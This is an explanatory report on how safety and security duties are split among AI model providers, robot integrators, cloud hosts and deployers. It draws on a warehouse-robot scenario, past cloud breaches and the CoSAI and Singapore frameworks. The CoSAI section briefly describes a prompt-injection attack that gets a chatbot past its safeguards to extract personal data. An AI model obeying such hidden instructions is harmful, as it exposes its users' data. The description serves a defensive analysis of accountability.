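# Dividing safety duties among model providers, robot integrators and deployers

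## The companies behind a robot and the duties to be divided

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or a vehicle. For decades, robots ran on software engineers wrote for a single job. Some now run on a general AI model, which can turn a plain request ("put the large boxes on the lower shelf") into a series of movements that nobody programmed. Several companies are usually involved in such a robot. One trains the model, another builds the body, a third combines them for a particular task, and a fourth uses the robot around people.

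It is unsettled which of these companies should have to keep those people safe. In *Embodied AI*, a review of the technology's risks and of policy in the US, the EU and the UK, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) list unclear accountability and liability among its social risks. They give the example of a highly autonomous surgical robot that removes a healthy organ by mistake, and ask whom to blame and how to collect damages. But the question of who owes which safety duties arises well before any injury. A safety duty is an obligation to do something that prevents harm, such as testing, guarding, warning, updating or reporting.

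### Who supplies what

The model provider trains an AI model and supplies it to others, as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or as an online service. The robot manufacturer builds the physical robot and its basic controls. The integrator combines the robot, model, tools and safeguards into a working installation for a particular task. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the robot to use and controls the place where it works.

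Two more parties sometimes join them. A cloud host rents out the computers on which the model runs, and a remote operator takes over the controls when the robot gets stuck. Most current applications of humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, are specialised and often need a human at the controls, according to a release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

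A single company can hold more than one of these roles. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, observe that some firms work on the robot's software "brain", others on its body, and a few try both. AGIBOT, a Chinese firm, is one of the few that try both. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) ranks it as the largest seller of humanoids and describes the general robot model it is developing for itself. HumanoidMegaHub, a site that tracks the industry, reported in December 2026 that Amazon had also built its own robot model, which was already running on 500 robots. A company that makes both model and body can settle most of the division of safety work internally. Dividing the work is harder when the roles sit in separate companies, because each has its own contract, trade secrets and view of where its job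 ends.

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025. The federation also counted sales that year of 117,500 transport and logistics robots and about 7,000 full-size humanoids. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub. Forecasts for the whole year range from Counterpoint's figure of just over 50,000 to the 82,000 cited by Rachman and colleagues. The shipment estimates are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, they range from 19,100 worldwide, in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), to more than 40,000 from China alone, which Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) takes from a Chinese industry report. These totals do not separate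 robots that run on a general AI model from the rest.

### One instruction in a parcel warehouse

In a hypothetical case, a parcel warehouse leases a mobile robot with an arm from an integrator. Leasing is a realistic assumption, since it has already overtaken outright sale for transport and logistics robots in the US, according to the federation, as reported by LiveNews.co.nz. A robot manufacturer built the body. An outside provider offers the planning model as an online service that runs on a cloud host's computers. The integrator bought the body, added cameras and a gripper, and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on pictures of parcels and pallets.

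A supervisor types "clear the cartons at the end of aisle four". The robot rolls up, and its arm slowly pulls a heavy carton out of the bottom of a stack. The arm never touches the worker kneeling behind the stack to scan a label, but the stack topples onto her and breaks her ankle.

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on general models. It breaks the path from camera to motor into modules, which is useful for tracing what happened in aisle four, but it describes them only in technical terms. Which company controls each module depends on the contracts, and the warehouse's arrangement is just one possibility.

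The first step, perception, turns the state of the surroundings, *s*, into an observation, *o*. The integrator chose the cameras and the software that detects objects in the image, but the warehouse operator controls the lighting and whatever stands in the aisle.

The planning module then takes the instruction, *u*, and everything observed so far, *o*, and produces a plan, *p* = G(*u*, *o*). G is the provider's model, fine-tuned by the integrator, so both companies have shaped it and neither fully knows the other's work. The plan was to start with the carton nearest the gripper.

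A policy module turns the plan and the observation into an action, *a* = Π(*o*, *p*), in this case closing the gripper on that carton and drawing it back. The integrator trained a small model for this step. Other robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Such a model handles both planning and policy, so its provider controls more of the path from input to movement.

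The manufacturer's software handles the remaining steps. Its kinematics module computes motor commands that the arm can physically carry out, *c* = K(*a*, *x*), where *x* is the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. Its execution module then drives the motors. Gong and colleagues call the systems around the whole chain middleware and supporting infrastructure. These are the integrator's software for passing messages between modules, the warehouse's wireless network and the cloud host's remote servers.

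The inputs to each step matter when dividing duties. K takes in the action and the robot's own state, but not the instruction or the picture of the stack. The arm would therefore still have pulled out the wrong carton even if the manufacturer's control software were flawless. In this scheme, only the planning and policy modules, which the provider and the integrator made, have the information about the surroundings needed to act on whether a carton is holding up the ones above it.

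The robot also has a safety-rated controller. This separate hardware and software, built to a certified reliability, stops or limits the robot whatever the AI model commands. The manufacturer supplied the controller, and the integrator set its limits on speed and force. It worked correctly but had no effect because the arm stayed within every limit. Engineers call this kind of danger a semantic hazard because it comes from the meaning of an action rather than its speed or force. Perlo and colleagues give the domestic example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

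### The robot behind the fence

Most robots in use today pose a much milder form of the problem. Rachman and colleagues describe them as single-purpose industrial units that spray-paint cars or assemble circuit boards over and over. According to Gong and colleagues, this first generation follows rigid, pre-programmed paths with high precision but cannot adapt. A typical installation stands inside a fence, and opening the gate stops the arm.

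Dividing the safety work for such a machine is comparatively easy. The integrator writes the path, so it can examine every movement before the first shift, work out where a person could get caught, and put the fence there. The manufacturer is responsible for the arm and its brakes. The factory maintains the gate and keeps its staff outside the fence. Robot safety standards developed around arrangements like this one.

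A later generation of robots can map a building and plan a route around obstacles, but they still rely on a mathematical model that engineers wrote. Gong and colleagues note that these systems do not understand what objects and instructions mean. Such a robot might have steered around the stack in aisle four, but it could not have acted on the supervisor's typed request.

A robot controlled by a general model generates its movements only after it receives an instruction. The integrator can test a few thousand requests beforehand, but the supervisor will eventually type one that wasn't tested. A fence also offers little protection in a warehouse where the robot's job requires it to share the aisles with people. The old division of labour worked because one company could examine all the robot's movements in advance, which is not possible for the warehouse robot.

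### Duty, liability and cost

After an accident like this one, the duty to prevent it may have belonged to one company, while another has to compensate the worker and a third bears the final cost. People tend to treat these three responsibilities as one.

A safety duty applies before anything goes wrong, so a regulator may fine a company for skipping a hazard assessment even if nobody has been hurt. Liability is the obligation to pay for harm once it has happened, and it can arise without neglect of a duty. In many legal systems, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. How much each company finally pays also depends on its contracts and insurance.

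An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the worker's losses are $300,000 and a court orders the integrator to pay the full amount, leaving aside any insurance the warehouse carries for injuries to its staff. The integrator can then try to recover a share from the other companies, which lawyers call recourse. Its contract with the model provider includes an indemnity, under which the provider covers the integrator's losses from third-party claims, but only up to $40,000, equal to a year's fees. The integrator's insurer pays $200,000. The integrator bears the remaining $60,000 and can expect a higher premium next year.

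The provider has paid about 13% of the loss, even if the root cause was its planning model, which only it could have corrected for every customer at once. The warehouse has paid nothing, even if the cause was its habit of piling cartons beside a walkway. In either case, this split doesn't establish who should test the model next time.

A proposal can therefore settle one of these matters and leave the others open. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification, which would create duties, and clearer liability rules, which would settle who pays after harm occurs. A legislature could adopt either without the other. Much of the disagreement about robots and responsibility is between people answering different questions.

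### Eight safety tasks

Talk of "responsibility for safety" stays vague until it becomes a list of jobs. The warehouse needs at least eight.

| Safety task | What it involves in the warehouse | Obvious owner |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | Listing what could go wrong, how likely it is and how badly it could end | The integrator, for the hazards it can foresee |
| Model testing | Checking the plans that the fine-tuned model produces | None |
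| Speed and force limits | Building the safety-rated controller and choosing its settings | The manufacturer builds it, the integrator sets it |
| Site layout | Keeping walkways clear and stacks low | The warehouse |
| Training | Teaching staff where to stand and what to ask of the robot | The warehouse, with the integrator's instructions |
| Updates | Checking the whole robot again after any company changes its software | None |
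| Monitoring | Spotting near misses before they turn into injuries | None |
| Incident reporting | Getting news of an injury to every company that could act on it | None |

Most of the tasks with a clear owner were also necessary for fenced robots. Ownership of hazard assessment is only partly clear. The integrator is the natural company to do it, but it can identify hazards only as well as it understands a model that someone else trained.

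The duty to test the model does not clearly belong to either the provider or the integrator. The provider tested its general model, but not in the aisle where the robot will work. The integrator knows the aisle but probably cannot inspect the provider's training data. Fine-tuning by the integrator makes the duty harder to assign, because both companies then have fairly reasonable arguments. The provider can say that its tests no longer apply to a model another company has altered, and the integrator can say that it only taught the model about parcels and left its general judgement unchanged.

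Updates raise the same problem repeatedly during the lease. If the provider replaces its model overnight, an instruction that was harmless one day may produce a different plan the next, and the warehouse may not know that the model has changed. The provider can check the new model in isolation, but not in combination with the particular gripper, cameras and aisles at this site. If the provider had released its weights for download, the integrator would decide when to switch versions, but the provider could not push out a correction.

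Monitoring is hard partly because there are so many mistakes to review. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. In the warehouse, nearly all of those would be dropped parcels and missed grips. Somebody has to pick out the one that nearly brought down a stack, and the evidence is scattered. The provider holds the record of images and plans, the robot's own computer stores the motor data, and the witness who jumped out of the way works for the warehouse.

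Incident reporting suffers from a related mismatch. Gong and colleagues stress that risks in these robots can enter at one layer and appear at another, so they sort the research by where a problem originates. People first learn of an accident, however, where its consequences appear. The warehouse learns of the broken ankle within minutes, and it may well restack the cartons and consider the matter closed. The provider's model could be planning the work of robots in hundreds of other buildings, but the provider will hear about the accident only if someone reports it.

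There are four positions on how to divide these tasks and their consequences. Under division by layer and by contract, each company would be responsible for the part it controls, and the companies would agree on the boundaries among themselves, much as cloud computing firms divide security work with their customers. Under the single-company position, one firm, usually the integrator or the manufacturer, would be answerable for the finished robot no matter who supplied its parts. Under separate duties on model providers, the law would require testing, disclosure and correction from the companies that train the models, whatever their contracts say. Under joint and several liability, the worker could recover her whole loss from any one of the liable companies, and the companies would then have to settle their shares with one another.

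## How cloud providers and customers divided security, and where it failed

The idea of dividing robot safety by layer draws on cloud computing, in which a business stores its data and runs its software on another company's computers. A mistake by either company can let attackers in, so the large cloud firms publish a shared responsibility model, which divides security tasks between provider and customer. In Dark Reading's *What Is the Shared Fate Model?* (2024), Nick Godfrey of Google Cloud said the model is as old as cloud technology, so it has a long record, including some expensive failures.

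### Security "of" the cloud and "in" the cloud

The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides security between Amazon and its customers. Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that lets many customers share one machine. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers its data, its settings and the permissions it grants.

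The division of security duties between cloud provider and customer depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual machine from Amazon must install security updates for the operating system, maintain every application it adds and configure the firewall. If the customer rents only storage, Amazon runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer decides who may read the files and how to encrypt them. Google Cloud similarly describes the provider taking on more duties as customers move from rented machines to managed platforms to finished software.

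| What the customer rents | The provider's share | The customer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Buildings, hardware and network | Operating system, applications, firewall settings, access and data |
| A managed platform | All of that, plus the operating system and the platform | Data, with application security and access shared between the two |
| Finished software, such as web e-mail | Nearly everything, including the application | Who may log in, and what data they put there |

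The customer always keeps some security duties, however much the provider takes on. Microsoft lists four: the customer's data, its accounts, the devices its staff use and the management of access.

A robot's planning model could belong at either end of this table. Downloadable weights resemble a rented machine because the integrator runs and updates them itself, while an online model is closer to finished software.

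The division let customers and auditors see who was responsible for each security task. Suppose a shop that takes card payments moves its systems to Google's cloud. The card industry's security standard still applies, and Google publishes a matrix that allocates the standard's requirements between itself and the customer. When the auditor asks about locks on the server room, the shop can hand over Google's evidence, because it inherits that protection. The shop has to produce its own evidence for the firewall rules on the machines it rents. AWS likewise supplies compliance documents for its customers' auditors, and identifies tasks that both sides must perform separately, such as training their own staff. A contract can refer to the same division of tasks, so the two companies don't have to negotiate each one from scratch.

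This was an achievement, and nothing as widely accepted exists for the warehouse robot. Microsoft also argues that the arrangement improves security overall, because a company running its own data centre often lacks the money and staff to do all the work. That seems plausible for the tasks the provider takes over, but most of the problems arose in the tasks left to customers.

### Capital One and the limits of a clear line

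Capital One, a large American bank, was a willing and experienced cloud customer. It had been closing its own data centres, of which it had eight in 2014, and planned to have none by the end of 2020, according to *After the Capital One Breach, Should Big Business Fear the Public Cloud?* (Hackett, 2019). In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former employee of Amazon's cloud business, copied the records of about 106 million of the bank's credit card applicants, about six million of them Canadian. The records included 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers, according to *Revising Cloud Contracts In Light Of Capital One Cyberattack* (Smith and Ganguli, 2019).

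Krebs on Security (2019) explained how the theft worked. The bank ran a firewall on a machine it rented from Amazon, and a faulty setting let outsiders make the firewall send requests on their behalf, a flaw called server-side request forgery. Thompson used it to send a request to Amazon's metadata service, an internal address that gives each rented machine information about itself, including temporary credentials. The service supplied the credentials because the request came from the bank's own machine. They carried far more permissions than a firewall needs, so she could list and download the bank's stored files.

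Under the published division of duties, the customer was responsible for both the firewall setting and the permissions. Amazon said its cloud had not been compromised and had "functioned as designed" (AWSInsider, 2019). That was accurate, but the design gave credentials to any request that appeared to come from the machine, and only Amazon could change that. In November 2019, Amazon introduced a second version of the metadata service, which blocks many forged requests by requiring the caller to obtain a session token first. Customers had to opt in, and Amazon did not make the new version the default for newly released machine types until 2024.

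Amazon sold safeguards before the theft. Krebs on Security lists several of its products for detecting unusual transfers, filtering forged requests and finding sensitive data. In 2018 William Bengston, then a security engineer at Netflix, also published a series of blog posts on how Netflix detected and prevented the theft of cloud credentials. Capital One hired him as director of cloud security in about June 2019, some three months after the theft. The company had money and long experience of the cloud but still left the gap open, so the failure is hard to blame on ignorance of how security duties were divided.

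The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before moving major systems to the cloud, and for then being slow to correct the deficiencies (OCC, 2020). The penalty enforced the bank's duty to assess risks and fix deficiencies, but it compensated nobody because the money went to the US Treasury.

### What the courts made of Amazon's role

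Capital One customers filed more than 60 lawsuits over the hack, and the combined complaint accused both the bank and Amazon of negligence. In September 2020 a federal court in Virginia rejected most of the companies' arguments for dismissing the claims. The ruling let the case continue despite what Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) called Amazon's "indirect relationship" with the people affected, but it did not find Amazon liable.

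The central dispute was whether either company owed those people a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, independent of any contract. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court's Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020), Capital One argued that Virginia's negligence law had so far covered only physical injury, not economic loss, and Amazon joined its request for the court to reconsider. The federal judge found Virginia law unsettled and referred the matter to the state's highest court in 2021, according to Privacy World. That court declined to take it.

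Amazon then asked for judgment in its favour, arguing that it owed the bank's customers no duty. The parties settled before the judge ruled. Under the terms described in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2022), Capital One would pay $190 million into a fund for about 98 million US residents, or about $1.94 per person before legal fees, and the residents would give up their claims against both companies. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) made the deal final, leaving the question of Amazon's duty unanswered after more than two years of litigation. Any recourse between the bank and Amazon would have been separate.

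Amazon won outright in Canada. The Court of Appeal for Ontario's *Del Giudice v. Thompson* (2024) upheld the dismissal of claims against Amazon and the bank, noting that Amazon had provided no service to the plaintiffs, who did not know it existed. The Supreme Court of Canada (2024) declined to hear a further appeal that September. But the case was unusually weak. The plaintiffs had expanded a fairly ordinary claim about stolen data into a $240 billion action with 19 legal grounds, and the lower court had found that their pleadings "egregiously" broke the rules.

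A California federal court leaned the other way in October 2024, in a case about Accellion, which supplied file-transfer software. The judge allowed a negligence claim to proceed because consumers had plausibly alleged that the company owed them a duty of care (Inside Class Actions, *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed*, 2024). This was also an early ruling, but the cases show that a supplier and its customer can agree clearly on who does what without settling what either owes to a third person.

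### Snowflake: a task without a default

In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data in the cloud, and took their data. Malware had stolen the passwords from computers used by the customers' staff and contractors. Some had been stolen as early as 2020 and still worked. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated the thefts and reported in June 2024 that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that might have been exposed. AT&T, one of the victims, lost call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers.

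Mandiant found no evidence that the criminals broke into Snowflake's own systems. The accounts they entered lacked multi-factor authentication, a second login step such as a code on a phone. Customers are responsible for managing logins under every version of the shared responsibility model, so by that standard they had failed.

Snowflake had made the task harder than necessary. Users had to enrol in the second login step themselves, and until mid-2024 administrators had no simple setting to require it for everyone. Snowflake added one that July. In October it made the second step the default for people in newly created accounts, and in December it announced that it would phase out password-only logins. Customers are still formally responsible for the task, but Snowflake is removing their option to neglect it.

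### Microsoft: a failure customers could not prevent

A year earlier, the provider had been at fault. Intruders linked to China read mail held in Microsoft's Exchange Online service by forging the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major security incidents, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that they used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too.

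The board counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department alone lost about 60,000 e-mails. Customers could not have kept the intruders out with better passwords or an extra login step, because the forged tokens bypassed both. The board called the intrusion preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. For example, the company had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after the procedure caused an outage, and had no automatic system to take over.

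A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion. The department paid for a premium licence that included detailed logs of access to individual messages, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual patterns. Customers on cheaper licences lacked those logs and could not have spotted the same signs. Customers were nominally responsible for monitoring their accounts, but Microsoft held the evidence and charged extra for it. After the intrusion, Microsoft agreed to include more logs at no additional cost, and the board recommended that cloud providers make such logs a standard part of their services.

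The parcel warehouse would be in much the same position if a contract made it responsible for spotting near misses, because the model provider holds the images and plans. A duty to monitor is of little use unless whoever holds the records is also required to hand them over.

### Who is at fault in a forecast

In 2015, the research firm Gartner predicted that customers would be at fault for 95% of cloud security failures through 2020. *Is the Cloud Secure?* (2019) raised the figure to 99% for the years through 2025. People in the industry often repeat these forecasts as if they were measurements.

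Even an actual count of failures would depend on how the counter assigns responsibility. Capital One, the 165 organisations that Mandiant and Snowflake notified, and the 22 in the Microsoft intrusion make 188. If customers are held responsible for Capital One and the 165, they account for 88% of the failures. If just one task, preventing logins with a password alone, is assigned to Snowflake instead, the customers' share of the same 188 falls to one, or about 0.5%. These three well-known cases are not a random sample, and some of the 165 may have lost nothing.

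Google Cloud states that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration, and concludes that providers should supply safer settings to begin with. Even when the customer is responsible for choosing a setting, it can be so confusing, or so dangerous by default, that the provider is better placed to prevent the error.

Companies may soon quote similar statistics about robot integrators and deployers. Readers would learn little from a finding that most accidents follow "improper use" unless they also knew who had defined proper use and whether people on site could realistically have complied.

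### Google's "shared fate"

Google responded by proposing what it calls shared fate, which keeps the division of tasks but asks the provider to help customers carry out their part. Godfrey, quoted in ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, argues that the existing boundaries are too rigid and can leave security gaps. Google also concedes that responsibility for handling incidents is hard to define, since customers often need the provider's help to investigate them. Dark Reading's *Why Shared Fate Is a Better Way to Manage Cloud Risk* describes the finger-pointing that commonly follows a breach.

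In practice, shared fate consists largely of safer starting points. Google offers blueprints, which are configurations with its recommended protections already switched on. Its security teams update many of them, and outside testers check them. Google also has an insurance programme with Munich Re and Allianz. Customers can send the insurers data about their security to get a quote, which gives them some financial reason to fix weak settings.

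The name implies a larger commitment than Google describes. Google offers advice, tools and access to insurance, but does not say it will bear a customer's losses. Munich Re and Allianz carry the insured risk, and the customer pays the premium. Google sells some of the tools it recommends, so the programme serves its commercial interests as well as its customers' security. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, credits Google with championing the idea but notes that customers remain accountable even when they rent finished software. It also points out that customers give up control in exchange for convenience, and a standard configuration will suit some of them badly.

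Still, the part of the proposal about defaults fits the record well. Amazon redesigned its metadata service, Snowflake moved to compulsory second logins and Microsoft widened access to its logs. After years of customers accidentally exposing stored files to the whole internet, Amazon also began in April 2023 to block public access to new storage areas unless the customer deliberately allowed it. In each case the provider made the repair by taking back a task or changing a default, and one company's decision reached a great many customers.

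This pattern comes from a handful of prominent cases and does not prove that central repairs always work better. Providers announce their changes, so those changes get more attention than a customer's quiet fix to its own permissions. The settlement also required Capital One, a customer, to improve its security practices for at least two years. New defaults also take time to spread, because changing them may break older systems. This would be worse for robots, because a new default in a planning model would create the problem of untested updates at every site at once.

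### Where a robot differs from a rented computer

The losses in these cases were mostly money, time and privacy. A robot can cause physical injuries, such as a broken ankle, that a later payment or password reset cannot undo. The law also tends to treat the two kinds of harm differently. Capital One's argument in Virginia relied on the absence of physical injury. The Ontario court refused to compare Amazon with the maker of a defective product, partly because product cases involve a physical article that its maker intends somebody to use and that injures that person. Some of the defences that helped cloud companies may therefore be weaker for a robot's suppliers. It is unclear how much weaker they would be for a model provider, which supplies software and may never handle the robot.

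With robots, contracts also cover fewer of the people at risk. The credit card applicants had no agreement with Amazon but alleged one with Capital One, and the Virginia court relied on those alleged contracts when it confirmed its power to approve the settlement. In the warehouse, the worker kneeling behind the stack has an employer but no contract with the integrator, the manufacturer or the model provider. A delivery driver walking past might have no contract with any company involved. They are the people most exposed to a mistake, but neither chose the robot, read its instructions or had a chance to negotiate over who would check its plans.

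It is also hard to write down what the robot should do. Most tasks in the cloud model concern conditions that an engineer can describe and an auditor can inspect, such as whether a port is closed, an update is installed or a file is encrypted. There is no equivalent setting for "do not remove a carton that is holding up the others", because whether that is safe depends on the stack, the floor and the person behind it, which differ from one pile to the next. A robot can also cause harm without an intruder. In the three big breaches, somebody had to exploit a weakness, but the robot in aisle four hurt the worker while following an ordinary instruction from its own supervisor.

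Cloud firms have begun to extend their division of security duties to AI, and an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, has drawn up a broader framework. Microsoft takes responsibility for the infrastructure, the hosting of the model and "platform-level safeguards". Customers are responsible for how they apply the AI and for reducing the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in the material a model reads. That division works for a stolen password or an insecure server. It doesn't settle who is responsible for the toppled stack, because the integrator can blame the bad plan on the model's safeguards, while the provider can blame it on a poor application of a general model to a warehouse.

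## The case for dividing duties by layer and by contract

A supporter of dividing duties by layer would say that Microsoft's division is too coarse to settle the case of the toppled stack, because "safeguards" and "application" each cover dozens of separate jobs. If the companies listed every check the robot needs and assigned each one to a single company, they would have much less to argue about afterwards. They could do this in the contracts they already sign, without waiting for legislation.

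### Knowledge and price

The main argument for this division is that each party knows things the others would have to learn before taking over its job. The provider knows how it trained the model and which tests the model failed. The manufacturer knows how far the robot's arm travels after someone presses the stop button. The integrator chose the gripper, and the warehouse operator knows that its staff kneel behind stacks to scan labels.

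AI Singapore, a research programme, brought together people from industry, government and universities to discuss how AI developers and deployers should share responsibility. In that discussion, "deployer" includes companies that build products on someone else's model, so it covers integrators too. Norhashim, in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, reports that deployers have a distinctive view of the risks in their own sector and are well placed to test models for it. Developers, though, are often best placed to make changes when a failure affects the whole system.

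A written division of duties also lets companies price risk. Suppose an integrator expects one injury costing $300,000 for every 1,000 robots it leases for a year. It can add $300 a year to each lease, or buy insurance for about that much plus the insurer's margin. If tall stacks account for half the risk, it can offer a warehouse $150 off each lease for keeping them low, and the warehouse will accept if restacking costs less than that. The integrator could not make this offer if it were unclear who bears the risk of a falling stack.

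Some evidence suggests that AI companies do bargain this way. Norhashim notes that some developers promise to cover customers' losses from copyright and similar claims, and that banks negotiate specific terms with developers because banks are directly liable for faults in the AI they use. Both examples involve unusual advantages, though, because the developer chose the training data behind the copyright risk and banks are valuable customers. Insurance also works best when insurers have adequate information about the risk, and they have little accident history for robots that run on general models.

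### Five layers and one accountable party

The most detailed attempt at such a list is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose governing board approved it on 26 May 2026. People from Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google and Amazon helped write or review it. The framework extends the cloud industry's division to five layers, which correspond roughly to the companies in the warehouse.

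| Layer | What it covers | Nearest company in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage | Rules for use, legal compliance, staff training | The warehouse |
| AI information | Which data the system may use, and who may see it | The warehouse, with help from the integrator |
| AI application | The product built on the model, including its safeguards and its connections to other tools | The integrator |
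| AI platform | The computers and software that run the model | The cloud host |
| AI model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | The model provider |

The central rule is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity", meaning that one company answers for the result even if others do part of the work or support it. For example, the application developer is accountable for an application's safety systems, even though the customer carries out some of the work.

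CoSAI illustrates the rule with an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and extract personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for the barriers between customers' systems, which limit how far the damage spreads. The application developer is responsible for the safeguards, for checking inputs and for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and planning for incidents.

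The example replaces one unanswerable question, whose fault the breach was, with four that an investigator can answer. Each company can check whether its own control failed and repair it. This is an improvement on many past cloud breaches, after which companies blamed each other.

The rule of one accountable party weakens as the AI system becomes more independent. CoSAI grades autonomy from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where people only review what the system has done. Up to level 3, responsibility for the system's behaviour shifts from the user to the application developer. At levels 4 and 5, the company that supplies the agent software "assumes shared accountability" with the application developer. The warehouse needs one accountable party for a robot that acts on one typed request while its supervisor attends to something else, but such a robot is probably at level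 4, where accountability is shared.

The framework does not mention robots, and the coalition's statement of scope excludes safety, fairness and privacy to concentrate on security. None of the five layers covers the robot manufacturer, its arm or its safety-rated controller. A company could easily add a sixth layer for the robot's body, but the method may not suit physical harm. The chatbot's developer could have prevented the leak completely by denying the chatbot access to the database, but an integrator can't prevent physical harm that way because a warehouse robot needs access to cartons.

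The CoSAI framework also leaves liability to law and contracts. CoSAI advises companies to write consequences and remedies into their agreements at each boundary between layers.

### Singapore's advice to deployers

Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organisations that deploy AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own) remain accountable for what the agents do, however many suppliers are involved. IMDA issued the framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

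Deployers can use contracts to help carry out their responsibility. IMDA advises them to specify each party's obligations in their contracts, including those on security and performance. They should also ask suppliers to disclose what an agent can do and to provide logs of its actions. If gaps remain, the deployer should reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk, and perhaps limit what it uses the agent for or build its own.

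The guidance says that MSD, a drug company, by default confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own systems, because the vendor may not have tested them elsewhere. The warehouse could similarly keep the robot to aisles like those where the integrator tested it, and keep people out of the others. It would lose some of the flexibility it paid for, but it would know which conditions the integrator had tested.

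How far a model provider's duties should extend depends partly on whether the model is more like a raw material or a component. Participants in the AI Singapore discussion made both comparisons. The supplier of a raw material, such as steel, is responsible for little beyond its general quality, whereas the maker of a component has made design choices that affect the finished product. Norhashim explains that the component comparison implies greater liability, especially if only the developer knows the model's flaws. Open access to the model's inner workings would reduce that liability.

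That last point is weaker for robot models. An integrator that downloads a model's weights may still be unable to tell from them that the robot will pull the bottom carton from a stack first. To find out, it would have to run the model on stacks of cartons, which it could also do with a model it can only access online.

### Google and NVIDIA

The position is different in the documents suppliers publish. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, could do the planning in aisle four. Developers use it as an online service. It takes text, images, audio and video and outputs text, so other software has to turn its plans into movement.

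The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users to exercise discretion before using the model in production, commercial or public settings. It prohibits safety-critical uses, including those in healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Google DeepMind also reports significant gains on tests of semantic safety and of monitoring people's safety. The company is working on the kind of mistake that hurt the worker, but it does not yet let customers rely on these improvements.

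Google repeats the ban in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March. Customers acknowledge that Google has not tested its robotics models with every make of robot and that the models may behave unpredictably. Google gives them no warranty of performance or safety with their own hardware, and they agree to operate it "completely at your own risk". A separate clause makes them solely responsible for what agentic services do.

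The terms also affect monitoring. For paid use, Google logs prompts and responses for a limited time to detect breaches of its usage policy and make legally required disclosures. An integrator can't count on getting these records from Google months later, so if it wants to study near misses, it should save the images it sends and the plans it receives.

NVIDIA's GR00T is a family of vision-language-action models that anyone can download. In its *Safety & Security* card for version N1.6, NVIDIA states that it neither tested nor intended the model for mission-critical uses that require functional safety. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as the one that stops a robot arm when somebody opens the gate. Anyone who uses the model for such work does so at their own risk and is solely responsible for adding safeguards.

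NVIDIA says that, besides the success rate, it measured whether N1.6's movement was smooth and natural and whether the robot hit other objects. The arm in aisle four could have scored well on all of these measures and still brought down the stack.

The terms for the next version, N1.7, are broader. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* makes users responsible for the model's inputs and outputs, and for integrating it safely with guardrails and other safety mechanisms before deployment. It also calls for further testing with data from the particular use. Yet in its April announcement, NVIDIA (2026) called N1.7 "factory-floor ready" for material handling, packaging and inspection. The phrase refers to a licence that permits commercial production, but a warehouse manager could easily read it as a judgement about safety.

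NVIDIA introduced the successor, GR00T 2, on 9 November (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). The company planned to release the weights in December but had not published a licence as of 18 November, so N1.7 was still the newest version with known terms (Maldonado, 2026, *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*).

### Intrinsic and Universal Robots

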